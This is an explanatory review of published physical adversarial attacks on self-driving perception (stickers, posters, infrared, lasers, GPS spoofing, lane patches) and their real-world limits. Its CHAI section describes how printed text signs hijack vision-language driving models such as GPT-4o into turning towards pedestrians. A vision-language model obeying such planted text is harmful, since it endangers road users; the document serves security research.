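The method first uses a segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, to find the sign's border. A neural network then generates a pattern to fill the ring. The training loss rewards the network for lowering the classifier's score for the correct sign and penalises colours and textures that stand out from the surroundings. The method matches colour first and adds the texture penalty as the colours get closer, because people don't notice mismatched texture when the colour is wrong.

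A classifier can misread a speed limit even when the number is in plain view, because its training doesn't specify that the number is what matters. It uses whatever features separated the classes in training, and Ji and colleagues note that successful attacks often exploit edges and textures.

The researchers attacked four classifiers they had trained on Chinese traffic signs. The ring covered less than 10 per cent of the image on average, and the highest success rates on digital images ranged from 80 to 92 per cent, depending on the classifier. The researchers then printed altered signs and photographed them with a phone. The prints fooled the classifier they were designed for in 78.3 per cent of cases, and the other three in 43 to 52 per cent.

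These physical tests differ greatly from driving conditions. The researchers photographed A4 prints with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. A sheet of A4 is 21 centimetres wide, so at 1.5 metres it appears as wide as a 60-centimetre sign at about 4.3 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about a third of a second. The attacks succeeded less often as distance increased, even within this short range. The researchers cropped every photograph before classifying it, so they did not test whether a detector would still find the sign.

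The evidence that people would overlook the ring is also indirect. Ji and colleagues calculated how similar the altered images were to the originals, but list a study with human observers as future work.

### Pictures that only a machine takes for a sign

In an appearing attack, the attacker leaves real signs alone and puts up a picture that a detector mistakes for a sign. The picture can go on a billboard, a shirt or the back of a van. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called DiffSign.

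DiffSign uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a written description remains. The researchers adjust the model's inputs, including the starting noise, to make the following total as small as possible:

L = Lₛ + λL_d

Lₛ is small when the picture matches what the attacker wants people to see, such as a panda or a robot. L_d is small when a detector is confident that the picture contains the chosen traffic sign. The number λ sets the weight of L_d relative to Lₛ.

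Both terms are necessary. Without L_d, the detector classified the pictures as stop signs only 0.9 per cent of the time. Without Lₛ, the success rate stayed high, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP", so people could recognise them as stop signs too.

Ma and colleagues also investigated why people and detectors disagree about these pictures. They removed one feature of a stop sign at a time and asked 100 people whether they recognised the result. When they removed the word, only 19 per cent of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector still reported one in 82 per cent of the images. When they removed the octagonal shape instead, the detector's rate fell to 62 per cent. People seem to depend mainly on the word, whereas the detector depends more on shape and colour. An attacker can exploit this difference by including the features the detector uses and leaving out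 those a person would look for.

The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and filmed them outdoors while approaching from 30 metres away. The detector reported the chosen sign in 83.3 per cent of frames overall. The false 5 km/h limit worked in at least 96 per cent of frames in sun, cloud and darkness. The false stop sign was less reliable, working in 85.4 per cent of frames in sun, 74.7 per cent in cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. These tests required the software to find the "sign" in a scene as well as classify it, unlike the tests of edge patches.

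The researchers designed the pictures using YOLOv5, but the pictures also fooled other detectors. In daylight, the false stop sign's average success rate ranged from 64 per cent on YOLOv4 to 100 per cent on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv4, the rate dropped to 17 per cent at 25 to 30 metres, so Lu's objection about distance still applies to some models. Ma and colleagues say they do not know why the pictures work so well on other detectors.

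The attack's longer range affected whether a simulated car stopped. The car stopped for a DiffSign picture in all ten trials but never for pictures from three versions of earlier attacks. The researchers attribute this difference to the car recognising the older pictures too late. One of the earlier attacks worked only within about 15 metres, even on the detector its designers had used. Two production cars also showed the DiffSign pictures as signs on their displays.

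A picture like this would probably not fool a careful human driver. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. It might still attract attention, because only 41 per cent thought they were likely to come across such an image in daily life. However, a passer-by who finds a poster strange has little reason to report it as a danger to traffic.

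### Infrared light on a sign

Unlike stickers and posters, light leaves no evidence once the attacker switches it off. Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red that people can see. A filter in front of the sensor would block this light and make the car's sign reading harder to attack. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) reports that many carmakers leave the filter out because it adds cost, weakens the camera in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect.

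Earlier researchers used infrared lasers, and in 2024 Takami Sato and colleagues reported success rates of at least 80.5 per cent outdoors with a moving vehicle. A laser makes a large bright spot that can stop a classifier from identifying the sign correctly. But according to Zimmer and colleagues, the attacker can't vary the spot in enough ways to choose which sign the classifier mistakes it for.

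Zimmer and colleagues replaced the laser with an infrared lamp and a printed transparent film, which cast a pattern of lighter and darker blocks onto the sign. A computer finds the pattern by moving some of the blocks at random and keeping the change if it brings the classifier's scores closer to the desired mistake. This requires the classifier's scores but not its parameters. The equipment cost less than $50.

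The researchers tested five kinds of mistake with ten patterns each. The first column of results gives the share of patterns that worked on a stationary camera outdoors. The other two give the share of video frames in which the patterns worked as a car drove towards the sign from 30 metres away.

| Mistake | Stationary camera | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a much lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
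| Speed limit read as a much higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as any other | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

In a separate outdoor test, seven of ten patterns made the model misclassify a yield sign as a priority road sign. That mistake is particularly dangerous because the car would enter the junction as if it had priority, while drivers on the other road would expect it to give way.

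The researchers cropped the video frames before scoring them, so the high rates are better evidence about reading a sign than about finding one in a full street scene. Most tests used a small hobbyist camera with no infrared filter, although nine out of ten patterns also worked indoors on a type of camera that other researchers use in driving studies. The researchers also assumed that the car gives its camera priority over its map.

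Daylight is a more serious obstacle for the attacker. The outdoor tests took place with about 1,000 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) on the sign. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine when they tested their posters. In Zimmer's digital tests on German signs, the attack turned one speed limit into a much lower one 92.5 per cent of the time at 2,000 lux, and success rates generally fell as the simulated light grew stronger. The infrared lamp is therefore mainly a threat at dusk, at night, in deep shade or in a covered car park. Headlights made no significant difference, partly because regulations limit how much light they may cast at sign height.

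People see nothing unusual during the attack. A careful human driver or a police officer who came to investigate would read the sign correctly. Zimmer and colleagues reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two makers of camera sensors.

### Stripes from a flickering lamp

An attacker can also use visible light that flickers too quickly for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row from top to bottom, a method called a rolling shutter. If a lamp is on while the camera exposes some rows and off while it exposes others, the image contains bright and dark stripes.

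Suppose a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows and a lamp flashes 1,000 times a second. The lamp completes 20 cycles during one image, so it produces 20 bright stripes and 20 dark ones, each 25 rows high. A nearby sign 200 rows high would have four pairs of stripes across it, and a distant sign 50 rows high would have only one, so the pattern changes as the car approaches.

The stripes also move up or down from one frame to the next unless the flicker matches the camera's timing. Early versions of the attack could fool a classifier in single images, but a car that gets a different answer in every frame may ignore them all. In 2024 Dongfang Guo and colleagues described GhostStripe, a system that adjusts the light's timing to the camera and the car's movement. In their road tests it produced a stable wrong answer in up to 94 per cent of frames.

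This is the hardest of the light attacks to carry out. The lamp's timing has to match a particular camera, so a lamp that works on one make of car may not work on another. Bright sunlight also weakens the stripes because it lights every row of the image equally.

### How CHAI chooses the words and their appearance

In the attacks described so far, the software uses the text on a sign only to help choose a class such as "stop" or "80 km/h". A vision-language model can read any words in the scene and may treat them as instructions. *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI" (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), studied what happens when such a model also decides what a vehicle should do.

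Their driving test used DriveLM, a system that gives a vision-language model images from six cameras. The model answers a series of questions about what is ahead and what other road users may do, then chooses an action for the car, such as braking or turning left. Burbano and colleagues ran the test with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5.

Holding up a sign with a command on it often doesn't work. In one scene with people on a crossing, GPT-4o still chose to stop when a sign told it to proceed. It chose to drive on when the researchers changed the colours of the sign and kept the same word. An attacker therefore has to choose both the wording and the look of the sign, and CHAI searches for a combination π that will

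maximise Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ]

Here Iᵢ is one of the attacker's images of the scene, and g adds a sign with wording and appearance π to that image. The model f receives the altared image with the question p, and yᵢ is the command the attacker wants the model to give. The term 1[…] equals one if the model gives that command and zero otherwise, so the sum counts the images in which the attack succeeds. Using many images serves the same purpose as averaging over views of an adversarial patch.

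The search is difficult because an attacker can make a colour slightly redder and check whether that helps, but can't change a word gradually in the same way. CHAI therefore divides the work into two stages.

In the first stage, another language model proposes short phrases. The program adds each phrase to the images in plain, high-contrast colours and records how often the target model obeys it. The language model receives these results and proposes more phrases, until there is a shortlist of about ten.

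In the second stage, the program searches over the shortlist and the colours together. In each round, it tries random combinations, keeps the most successful ones, and makes similar ones more likely in the next round. It does not need to know the target model's parameters at either stage.

Burbano and colleagues measured how much each stage contributed, using the scenes in which the attacker wanted the car to proceed. With GPT-4o, phrases from the shortlist in plain colours succeeded 66.2 per cent of the time, and phrases picked at random from the shortlist with optimised colours succeeded 58.3 per cent. Choosing the phrase and colours together raised the rate to 84.2 per cent.

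### Results on two models and a small vehicle

Across all the driving commands, CHAI succeeded in 81.8 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and 54.7 per cent with InternVL on the images used to design the signs. The researchers then tried the same signs on new images and, in a separate trial, printed signs for a small robotic vehicle. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's command with and without a sign.

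| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The result for GPT-4o is striking because the model almost never gave the dangerous command without the sign. The DriveLM result for InternVL is much weaker than its 51 per cent success rate suggests. InternVL gave the attacker's command in a third of the new images with no attack, a rate of dangerous choices that already makes it unfit to drive. The sign added only about 18 percentage points, and the reported margin on each figure is about 15 points.

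Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, models that read better could be easier to attack this way, unless they also get better at judging which words to obey. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

In the small-vehicle trial, a second robotic vehicle blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. The researchers photographed the scene with the first vehicle's camera, varying the lighting and the sign's position, and counted how often the model answered that the vehicle should proceed. The trial confirms that a printed sign can still mislead the model after a real camera has recorded it, but the researchers did not count collisions. The only test in which a machine repeatedly moved in response to the model's decisions involved a simulated drone, which landed on the more dangerous of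 two roofs in 92 per cent of runs.

No production car was shown to be vulnerable to CHAI. The attack also assumes that the attacker can query the target model and knows its developers' standing instructions. That is realistic for a drone running a commercial chatbot model, but much less so for a robotaxi, whose operator keeps both the model and its instructions private.

### Corrupted facts and corrupted decisions

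A false stop sign causes the detector to report a sign that isn't there, and the planner responds reasonably to that report. In the CHAI experiments, the model could identify the important facts correctly and still select a dangerous action. In one DriveLM scene, GPT-4o at first selected braking for people on a crossing. With the attacker's sign in view, it selected a left turn, although it still identified the pedestrians, the other vehicles and the traffic signals. In the small-vehicle trial, its output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then interpreted the sign as meaning that moving forward was safe.

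The two kinds of error differ in whether the car would have acted correctly if its false belief about the sign had been true. If there really were a stop sign at the roadside, the car would be right to stop. But even if the attacker's sign were an official instruction to proceed, the car would be wrong to drive into people on the crossing. Even at a green light, the Highway Code allows drivers to go on only "if the way is clear".

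The sign that GPT-4o obeyed also seems to have misled it about a fact. GPT-4o justified the left turn by referring to the traffic signals, which suggests that it gave the attacker's sign an authority the sign did not have. Obeying a stop sign in an advertisement is the same mistake, so the boundary between the two kinds of error is not perfectly sharp. Still, a model that puts people's safety first would not have turned left, whatever authority it gave the sign.

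A language model's stated reasons may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Burbano and colleagues describe particular scenes in which the model still recognised pedestrians, but they do not count how often this happened across all the successful attacks. The examples therefore show that a model can recognise a pedestrian and still obey the sign, but not that it usually does.

The distinction helps identify which duty the car has broken and which component is at fault. If stickers or infrared light make a car miss a stop sign, the car has broken its duty to obey signs, and the detector or classifier is at fault. If a poster makes the car stop on a fast road, it has disrupted traffic and endangered the people behind it, and the component that reads signs is again at fault.

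In the CHAI experiment, the attacker's sign leads the car to break a different duty, to give way to pedestrians. The model may have perceived the pedestrians well enough, but it fails in the last step, when it chooses the action. An engineer who investigated only the pedestrian detector would find nothing wrong with it.

In a strictly modular car, the attack would have no obvious way to reach that last step, because the planner receives a list of objects and sign classes, which would not include the word "proceed" on a piece of card. CHAI requires a model that both reads the scene and influences the choice of action. Waymo's slower route and Nvidia's reasoning model bring this general kind of model into cars, though both companies describe other software that checks or selects the path. Burbano and colleagues tested neither system.

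A car with this weakness could pass a test of perception alone. It could also pass the broader "vision test" that Consumer Reports asked about, if no misleading words were in view. Counting safety-critical misses would not reveal the weakness either, because the software has not missed anybody. The tests would have to include scenes in which obeying written words would endanger a person in the car's path.

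The car also cannot ignore written words. The British draft principles require it to follow temporary restrictions, and road workers often direct traffic with handheld signs. Burbano and colleagues note that automated cars already struggle with such workers, and that checking the identity of everyone who holds up a sign is impractical on a public street. A car therefore has to obey some instructions from strangers. A worker's sign can legitimately direct the car onto the other side of the road, but its duty not to hit anyone there still comes first.

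## Attacks on traffic lights and lane lines

Traffic lights and lane lines regulate when and where a car may drive but don't physically stop it, so a car that misreads one seldom looks as if it is malfunctioning. It crosses the junction at normal speed or follows a gentle curve, which would be correct if the light were green or the lane bent that way.

### How a car chooses which light to read

A driver approaching a junction can often see several traffic lights at once, such as one for the turning lane and another at the next junction. Detecting them all is no use unless the car can tell which one it has to obey. Tang, Shen and Chen, in *Fooling Perception via Location*, explain how Baidu's Apollo software does this:

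1. The localisation component estimates where the car is.
2. The software looks up the next traffic light on a detailed map, which stores the light's position.
3. It calculates where that light should appear in the camera image.
4. It crops a rectangle around that point, making it larger than the light to allow for small errors in the map and the car's position.
5. One neural network finds the traffic lights in the rectangle, and another reads their colours.
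6. The software uses the light closest to the calculated point.

Cropping saves computing time and excludes most of the wrong lights. If the map contains a light but the software finds none in the rectangle, it reports "unknown" and the car stops.

The third step is a matter of perspective. A light Z metres ahead and X metres to the side appears

x = fX/Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the light is 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, so that it appears 75 pixels right of centre. If the car's estimate of its own position is 2 metres too far forward, the software looks 79 pixels from the centre, which is close enough to find the light. If the estimate is 2 metres too far to one side, the software looks 50 pixels away from the light. At that distance a housing 30 centimetres wide covers only 7 or 8 pixels.

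### False position signals

A sideways error in position can make a car read the wrong traffic light even if its cameras and neural networks work perfectly. Satellite positioning is vulnerable because civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them.

Tang and colleagues tested this on Apollo in a driving simulator, on a road with two junctions in a row. When the near light was red and the far one green, a moderate sideways shift moved the rectangle off the red light but kept the green one inside, and the car ran the red light. A larger shift left no light in the rectangle, and the car stopped at a green light. With the best settings, both attacks succeeded every time.

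The 100 per cent success rate is limited evidence, because the researchers ran each setting only five times and changed the position data inside the software instead of broadcasting a false signal. An attack that works only 55 per cent of the time would still succeed five times in a row in about one case in 20. If the shift came too late, the car had already decided to stop. If it came too early, the car could leave the road while correcting a position error that did not exist.

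The simulated car also relied on GPS alone. Most Level 4 cars combine GPS with LiDAR, so a false GPS signal does not determine the car's estimated position by itself. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which false signals still shifted the combined estimate by up to 10 metres, but they left the traffic light attack on these cars for later research.

### Printed patches under the light

Traffic lights usually hang out of reach, so they are harder to cover with stickers than road signs. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) instead put a printed pattern directly below the light, where a passer-by might take it for a poster.

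The pattern must make the detector label the real light green while still drawing a rectangle around it. If the detector misses the light, the software may find that a light on its map is missing. The researchers optimised the pattern for both aims. In some versions they also penalised large green areas, because the detector tended to report an extra green light on the poster. The attack was white-box, and a single pattern had to work across many images.

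The attack worked well on photographs from four public collections. The collection with the fewest classes of traffic light was the easiest to attack, and the patterns were more effective on larger lights.

Printed patterns were less successful than digital ones. In the first physical test, the researchers photographed a portable roadworks traffic light from 2 to 10 metres away. In digital images, the version that kept the rectangle in place had made the detector read red as green. Once printed, it hid the red light but did not make the detector report a green one. The smallest of three prints also failed to hide the red light as the camera moved further away. The researchers judged these results by eye and reported no success rates.

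In the second test, a research car based on an Audi Q5 drove itself around a closed test area in Karlsruhe. Its software combined detections over time and compared their positions with a map, which made the attack much harder. The software filtered out false lights on the posters and classed missing lights as "unknown". Where several lights applied to the car, an unaltered one overrode the altered one. Under a bright, clear sky, the pattern only slightly reduced the software's confidence.

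In cloudy weather, at junctions with a single traffic light, the car sometimes read red as green and continued without slowing. As it came closer, the reading could flicker between the two colours, so the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking fully. Within 2 metres it always read the light as red again, but too late to stop at the line, so it came to rest in the junction.

The paper leaves unclear how far the car was from the light when it steadily read the light as green. It puts the car 1 to 7 metres away during the tests, but also reports that the correct reading began to return below 7 metres. Either way, the correction came late. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car that first reads red at 7 metres can stop before the light only if it is travelling at about 24 km/h or less.

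The Karlsruhe test is good evidence that a printed poster can make an automated car run a red light. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because the paper gives no success rate for the road tests and the researchers designed the patterns using images of three lights in the test area.

### Laser light in the camera

An attacker can also change a traffic light's colour in the camera image without going near the light. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rolling Colors* by pointing a laser at the camera. A powerful beam whites out the whole image, but a weaker one mostly affects the part of the sensor that measures the laser's colour, so a green laser tints the image green.

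Most cameras on cars have a rolling shutter, so a short pulse of light tints only the rows being exposed at that moment. If those rows contain the traffic light, a green stripe covers the red lamp while the rest of the picture looks normal. The stripe must be strong enough to change the lamp's apparent colour but not so strong that the detector stops detecting the traffic light.

The researchers tested five stationary cameras and two recognition systems on a real traffic light. The table gives the averages across the cameras and the results for the most vulnerable camera, which the researchers believe is the type Tesla used.

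| Attempted change | Succeeded, all cameras | Succeeded, most vulnerable camera | Light not detected, all cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red to green | 20.53% | 30% | 34.59% |
| Green to red | 44.95% | 86.25% | 26.76% |

Attempts to turn a red light green more often made the software fail to detect the light than misread its color. A car with a map would normally stop when this happens, so many failed attacks on a red light would do no harm.

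The team first placed the laser inside the car, which avoided the separate problem of hitting a moving camera, and drove at 5 to 20 km/h. The false colour lasted for several consecutive frames in 23 of 27 runs, and for more than a second in the best ones.

One of the researchers then aimed the laser by hand from the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, and kept it on the camera in 77 of 88 runs. The software read red as green in 16 of 38 runs (42 per cent) and green as red in 9 of 50 (18 per cent). In the stationary tests, however, green to red was easier to cause, so it is unclear which error is easier to cause overall.

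The roadside test is impressive, but the car travelled at no more than about 20 km/h. The attacker also needs to know the camera's frame rate and can't see where the stripe falls in the image, so Yan and colleagues treat success as partly a matter of chance. A laser this powerful may injure the eyes of people in the car.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues later avoided having to aim at a moving target by pointing the laser at the traffic light itself, where reflectors inside the housing scatter the beam. Pavlitska and colleagues report that this attack worked from up to 25 metres away and succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time in indoor tests with a slow vehicle. Those tests covered only how the software classifies a light's colour, not whether it still detects the light.

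### Red read as green, and green read as red

Yan and colleagues list a collision as the outcome of reading red as green, and a trap as the outcome of reading green as red. Shen and colleagues similarly class reading red as green as a possible traffic violation, and a permanent false red as a loss of mobility that can leave the car stuck and block the road. Pavlitska and colleagues call reading green as red more critical, but this is probably a slip, because their road tests tried to make red read as green.

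Misreading a red light as green is clearly worse in a single incident than the reverse. The car can hit crossing traffic or a pedestrian at full speed, and the crossing drivers have a green light and little reason to expect a car to run the red.

The false reading need not last long. A car at 50 km/h that plans to brake gently must start 39 metres before the stop line, and within 23 metres it can't stop in time even with firm braking. It travels between those two points in a little over a second. The false colour lasted about that long in the best laser runs, although those took place at much lower speeds.

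When Yan and colleagues replayed their best results in a simulator, Apollo began to move or brake less than half a second after the light appeared to change. In some cases the car ran a red light and collided with other traffic.

A car that mistakes a green light for red usually only loses time, but a vehicle close behind could hit it. The following driver can see the green light, so they expect the stop even less than they would expect braking for a phantom obstacle. In the simulator, a false red also made the car stop in the middle of the junction, where it could block crossing traffic once that traffic has a green light.

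A car should need much stronger evidence to go than to stop. If entering on red is 100 times as harmful as stopping on green, the car should stop whenever the probability of a red light exceeds about 1 per cent. The same calculation balances missed obstacles against false alarms.

This rule makes it easier for an attacker to stop cars, since the attacker only has to keep the software from detecting the light. One stranded car is mostly a nuisance, but stopping many at once could worsen congestion, as waiting Waymo cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

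### How lane centring turns an image into steering

A car can stop when it can't read a traffic light, but a moving car that can't detect its lane still has to steer. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical lane-centring system determines where to steer.

The software first crops the road surface out of the front camera's image. A neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines, and the software fits a curve through each set of points:

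y(d) = c₀ + c₁d + c₂d² + …

Here y is the line's sideways position d metres ahead, and the numbers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on determine its shape. A straight line parallel to the car needs only c₀, while a bend needs the later terms.

The software then averages the two curves to get a path down the middle of the lane. A controller calculates the steering angle that best follows this path, and a motor turns the wheels towards that angle. An attack that bends one detected line by a metre moves the path by half a metre, and one that bends both lines by a metre in the same direction moves it by a full metre.

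The steering motor can change the wheels' angle by only a small amount at a time, which protects the car from brief errors. Sato and colleagues calculate that one completely wrong image could move a car at 72 km/h sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next image arrived. An attack must therefore fool the car over many images in a row. This is difficult because the car turns in response to the first few, and the turn changes what the camera records next.

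### Two degrees at 100 km/h

If an attack does fool enough images, a small steering error quickly becomes a large sideways movement. A car travelling at speed v with a heading error θ moves sideways at v sin θ. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, a steady error of 2 degrees gives

27.8 × sin 2° ≈ 0.97 metres per second

Sato and colleagues put the free space on each side of a Toyota RAV4, mirrors included, at 0.735 metres on an American highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. The car in the example reaches the highway line in about 0.76 seconds. On the local road at 50 km/h, the same error moves the car sideways at 0.48 metres per second, so it reaches the line in about 0.6 seconds.

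These times assume that the car is already pointing the wrong way. A car that starts out straight and turns with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² takes about one second to reach 2 degrees at 100 km/h. By then it has moved almost half a metre sideways, and it reaches the highway line after about 1.2 seconds in total. This acceleration is typical of a gentle bend, so it may not alarm the driver.

Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time to a hazard, based on a California handbook for commercial drivers. In that time, a steady error of 2 degrees moves the car 2.4 metres sideways, which puts most of it in the next lane. Even a driver who reacted in 1.6 seconds, the British courts' standard, would be too late to keep the car in its lane.

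### Small stickers and a Tesla

In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reported that stickers on a road had made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane while its driver assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The attack used three stickers, according to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*.

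The lab also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, but that required breaking into Autopilot's computer, while the stickers only changed what the camera recorded. However, according to the abstract Schneier quotes in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the research was based on full access to that computer. An attacker without that access might therefore find it harder to choose where to put the stickers.

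Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's physical environment, for instance by putting tape on the road. The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* adds that the driver must still step in when Autopilot makes a mistake. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, experts said the test fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

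Tesla's reply is reasonable for a Level 2 system but would not excuse the same mistake in a driverless car. Tape, spilt paint and old markings end up on roads even without an attacker, and a careful driver would not follow three stickers into oncoming traffic.

The Tesla result may not apply to every road because, according to Sato and colleagues, the test used a stretch without lane lines. They tested a different lane-centring system by digitally drawing false lines on roads that had real ones. False lines along a 12-metre stretch made the car leave its lane in only 2.5 per cent of cases, but lines along 36 metres did so in 54 per cent.

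Drawing false lane lines is still a serious threat because it takes little effort, according to *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021). The paper also says that the researchers who projected the pedestrian misled a Tesla at night by projecting lane lines from a drone.

### The dirty road patch

Sato and colleagues designed an attack for roads with clear lane lines, using a patch that looks like a dirty road repair. The patch's grey pattern leaves the real lines visible and is always darker than they are, so a person can still see where the lane goes.

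A computer designs the pattern by simulating how the car would turn in response to one image and what the camera would record from the new position. It repeats this for the following images, then adjusts the pattern so that the detected lane bends further to one side. On a 36-metre patch, this method succeeded in every case, while a version without the simulation, which optimised the pattern for different views of a single image, succeeded in only half.

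The researchers tested the attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. They took 40 ten-second recordings of real driving, half from highways and half from local roads, and tried to make the car veer left and right in each. They added the patches digitally and simulated the car's path.

The least visible pattern made the car leave its lane in 97.5 per cent of the 80 cases, after an average of 0.903 seconds. A slightly more visible one succeeded every time, in 0.887 seconds. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react once the car begins to drift is therefore more than 1.5 seconds too late.

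The 2.5-second figure may not apply here. It measures how long drivers take to brake, and someone with both hands on the wheel might feel it turn and resist sooner. But people who rely on automation may be slower. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40 per cent of drivers failed to prevent a crash 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working.

A cautious driver who notices the patch could also take over before the car reaches it. The researchers showed 100 people a series of images from the driver's viewpoint and asked whether they would take over. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25 per cent chose to take over just before the attack would take effect. With the two subtler patterns, fewer than 15 per cent did so 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, similar to the result for a clean patch.

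The researchers tested parts of the attack separately, without driving a car over a real patch. They filmed a printed road and patch at one-twelfth scale with OpenPilot's camera, and the system's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed for. In a driving simulator, the attack made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

The attack was white-box, and the main tests used patches 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, which would be a lot of material to lay in a traffic lane. Those tests used a version of OpenPilot from December 2019, so the success rates do not show how current systems would perform. They are also weak evidence about driverless cars, which usually have LiDAR and a detailed map to check the lane lines against.

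The last experiment used a real Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h. The researchers fed the false lane data from the simulation directly into OpenPilot and placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

The Camry's other safety features did not prevent these collisions. The lane departure warning did not go off because it used the same lane detector as the steering, and the attack had corrupted that detector's output. The collision warning sounded in five runs, an average of only 0.46 seconds before impact, and the researchers never observed automatic emergency braking. Cardboard reflects radar poorly, so the brakes might have responded to a concrete barrier or another car.

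## When a perception error becomes a dangerous manoeuvre

In the Camry test, the car hit the boxes because nothing between the lane detector and the wheels corrected the false lane. Most published attack success rates instead measure the share of images in which a model erred, and a car can make many such errors without doing anything dangerous.

### Two gaps between an attack and a crash

Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attacker has to cross. One, the system-to-AI gap, lies between a physical change, such as a sticker or a laser pulse, and the model error it is meant to cause. The posters under traffic lights only partly crossed this gap. The digital pattern made the model read a red light as green, but the printed one made the model miss the light instead.

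The AI-to-system gap is the difference between a model making an error and that error changing what the car does. A detector may miss a stop sign while the car is still too far away to need to brake. It may also miss the sign in a few frames without affecting the car, because the software that processes its output keeps the sign on its list of detected objects.

Few researchers had tested whether their attacks changed how the whole car behaved. The 53 papers in the review contained 63 entries for attacks and defences, and only 16 of these included a test of the whole car's behaviour, real or simulated. For camera object detection, the most popular target, the share was 7.4 per cent. Earlier reviews put the share at 100 per cent for attacks on drones and 94 per cent for attacks on speech recognition. Part of the difference is due to cost, since a suitable research vehicle cost about $250,000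 and a successful attack might wreck it.

### Twenty-six looks at a stop sign

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a stop sign that its detector can recognise from 60 metres away. The car must start braking firmly by the time it is 23 metres away, so it has 37 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, to detect the sign. At ten frames per second, the detector can process about 26 frames in that time.

An attacker now alters the sign so that the detector misses it in 90 per cent of frames. If the result in each frame is independent of the others, the probability of missing the sign in all 26 is

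0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.065

or about 6 per cent. At the other extreme, a single cause, such as the angle of the sun, could settle the result for the whole approach. The detector would then miss the sign in every frame on 90 per cent of approaches and in no frame on the rest. The component-level success is 90 per cent in both cases, but the correlated attack defeats the car about 14 times as often.

Real errors fall between these extremes. Consecutive frames look similar, so an adversarial pattern that works in one will usually work in the next, but its effect can change as the car gets closer.

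Where the errors occur also matters. An attack that hid the sign perfectly from 60 to 23 metres and then stopped working would succeed every time, even though it would score only 62 per cent over the whole approach. An attack that worked only in the last 23 metres would score 38 per cent but fail if the car had already started braking.

### How a tracker changes the odds

The calculation assumes that one detection is enough to make the car stop, but in practice the car responds to tracks. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended settings under which the car's tracker creates a track after 0.2 seconds of continuous detections and deletes it after two seconds of continuous misses.

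At ten frames per second, that means two detections in a row to create a track and 20 misses in a row to delete it. The creation rule filters out false alarms, but it also helps an attacker who wants to hide something. If the detector's errors were independent, the system would fail to create a track for the altered sign on about 79 per cent of approaches, compared with 6 per cent if one detection were enough.

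The deletion rule helps the car because, once the tracker has a track for the sign, the attacker has to keep the sign hidden for two seconds, during which the car travels 28 metres. A single detection in that time restarts the two-second count.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an ordinary hiding attack needs a success rate above 98 per cent to erase an object, because at 30 frames per second it must succeed on 60 frames in a row. They are right that the attack needs an unbroken run of successes, but a percentage is a poor way to express this. If errors were independent, an attack with a 98 per cent success rate would succeed on all of a given 60 frames only about 30 per cent of the time. An attack that worked for two seconds and then failed for two seconds would average only 50 per cent, yet it would delete the object's track.

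### Stop signs in 45 simulated conditions

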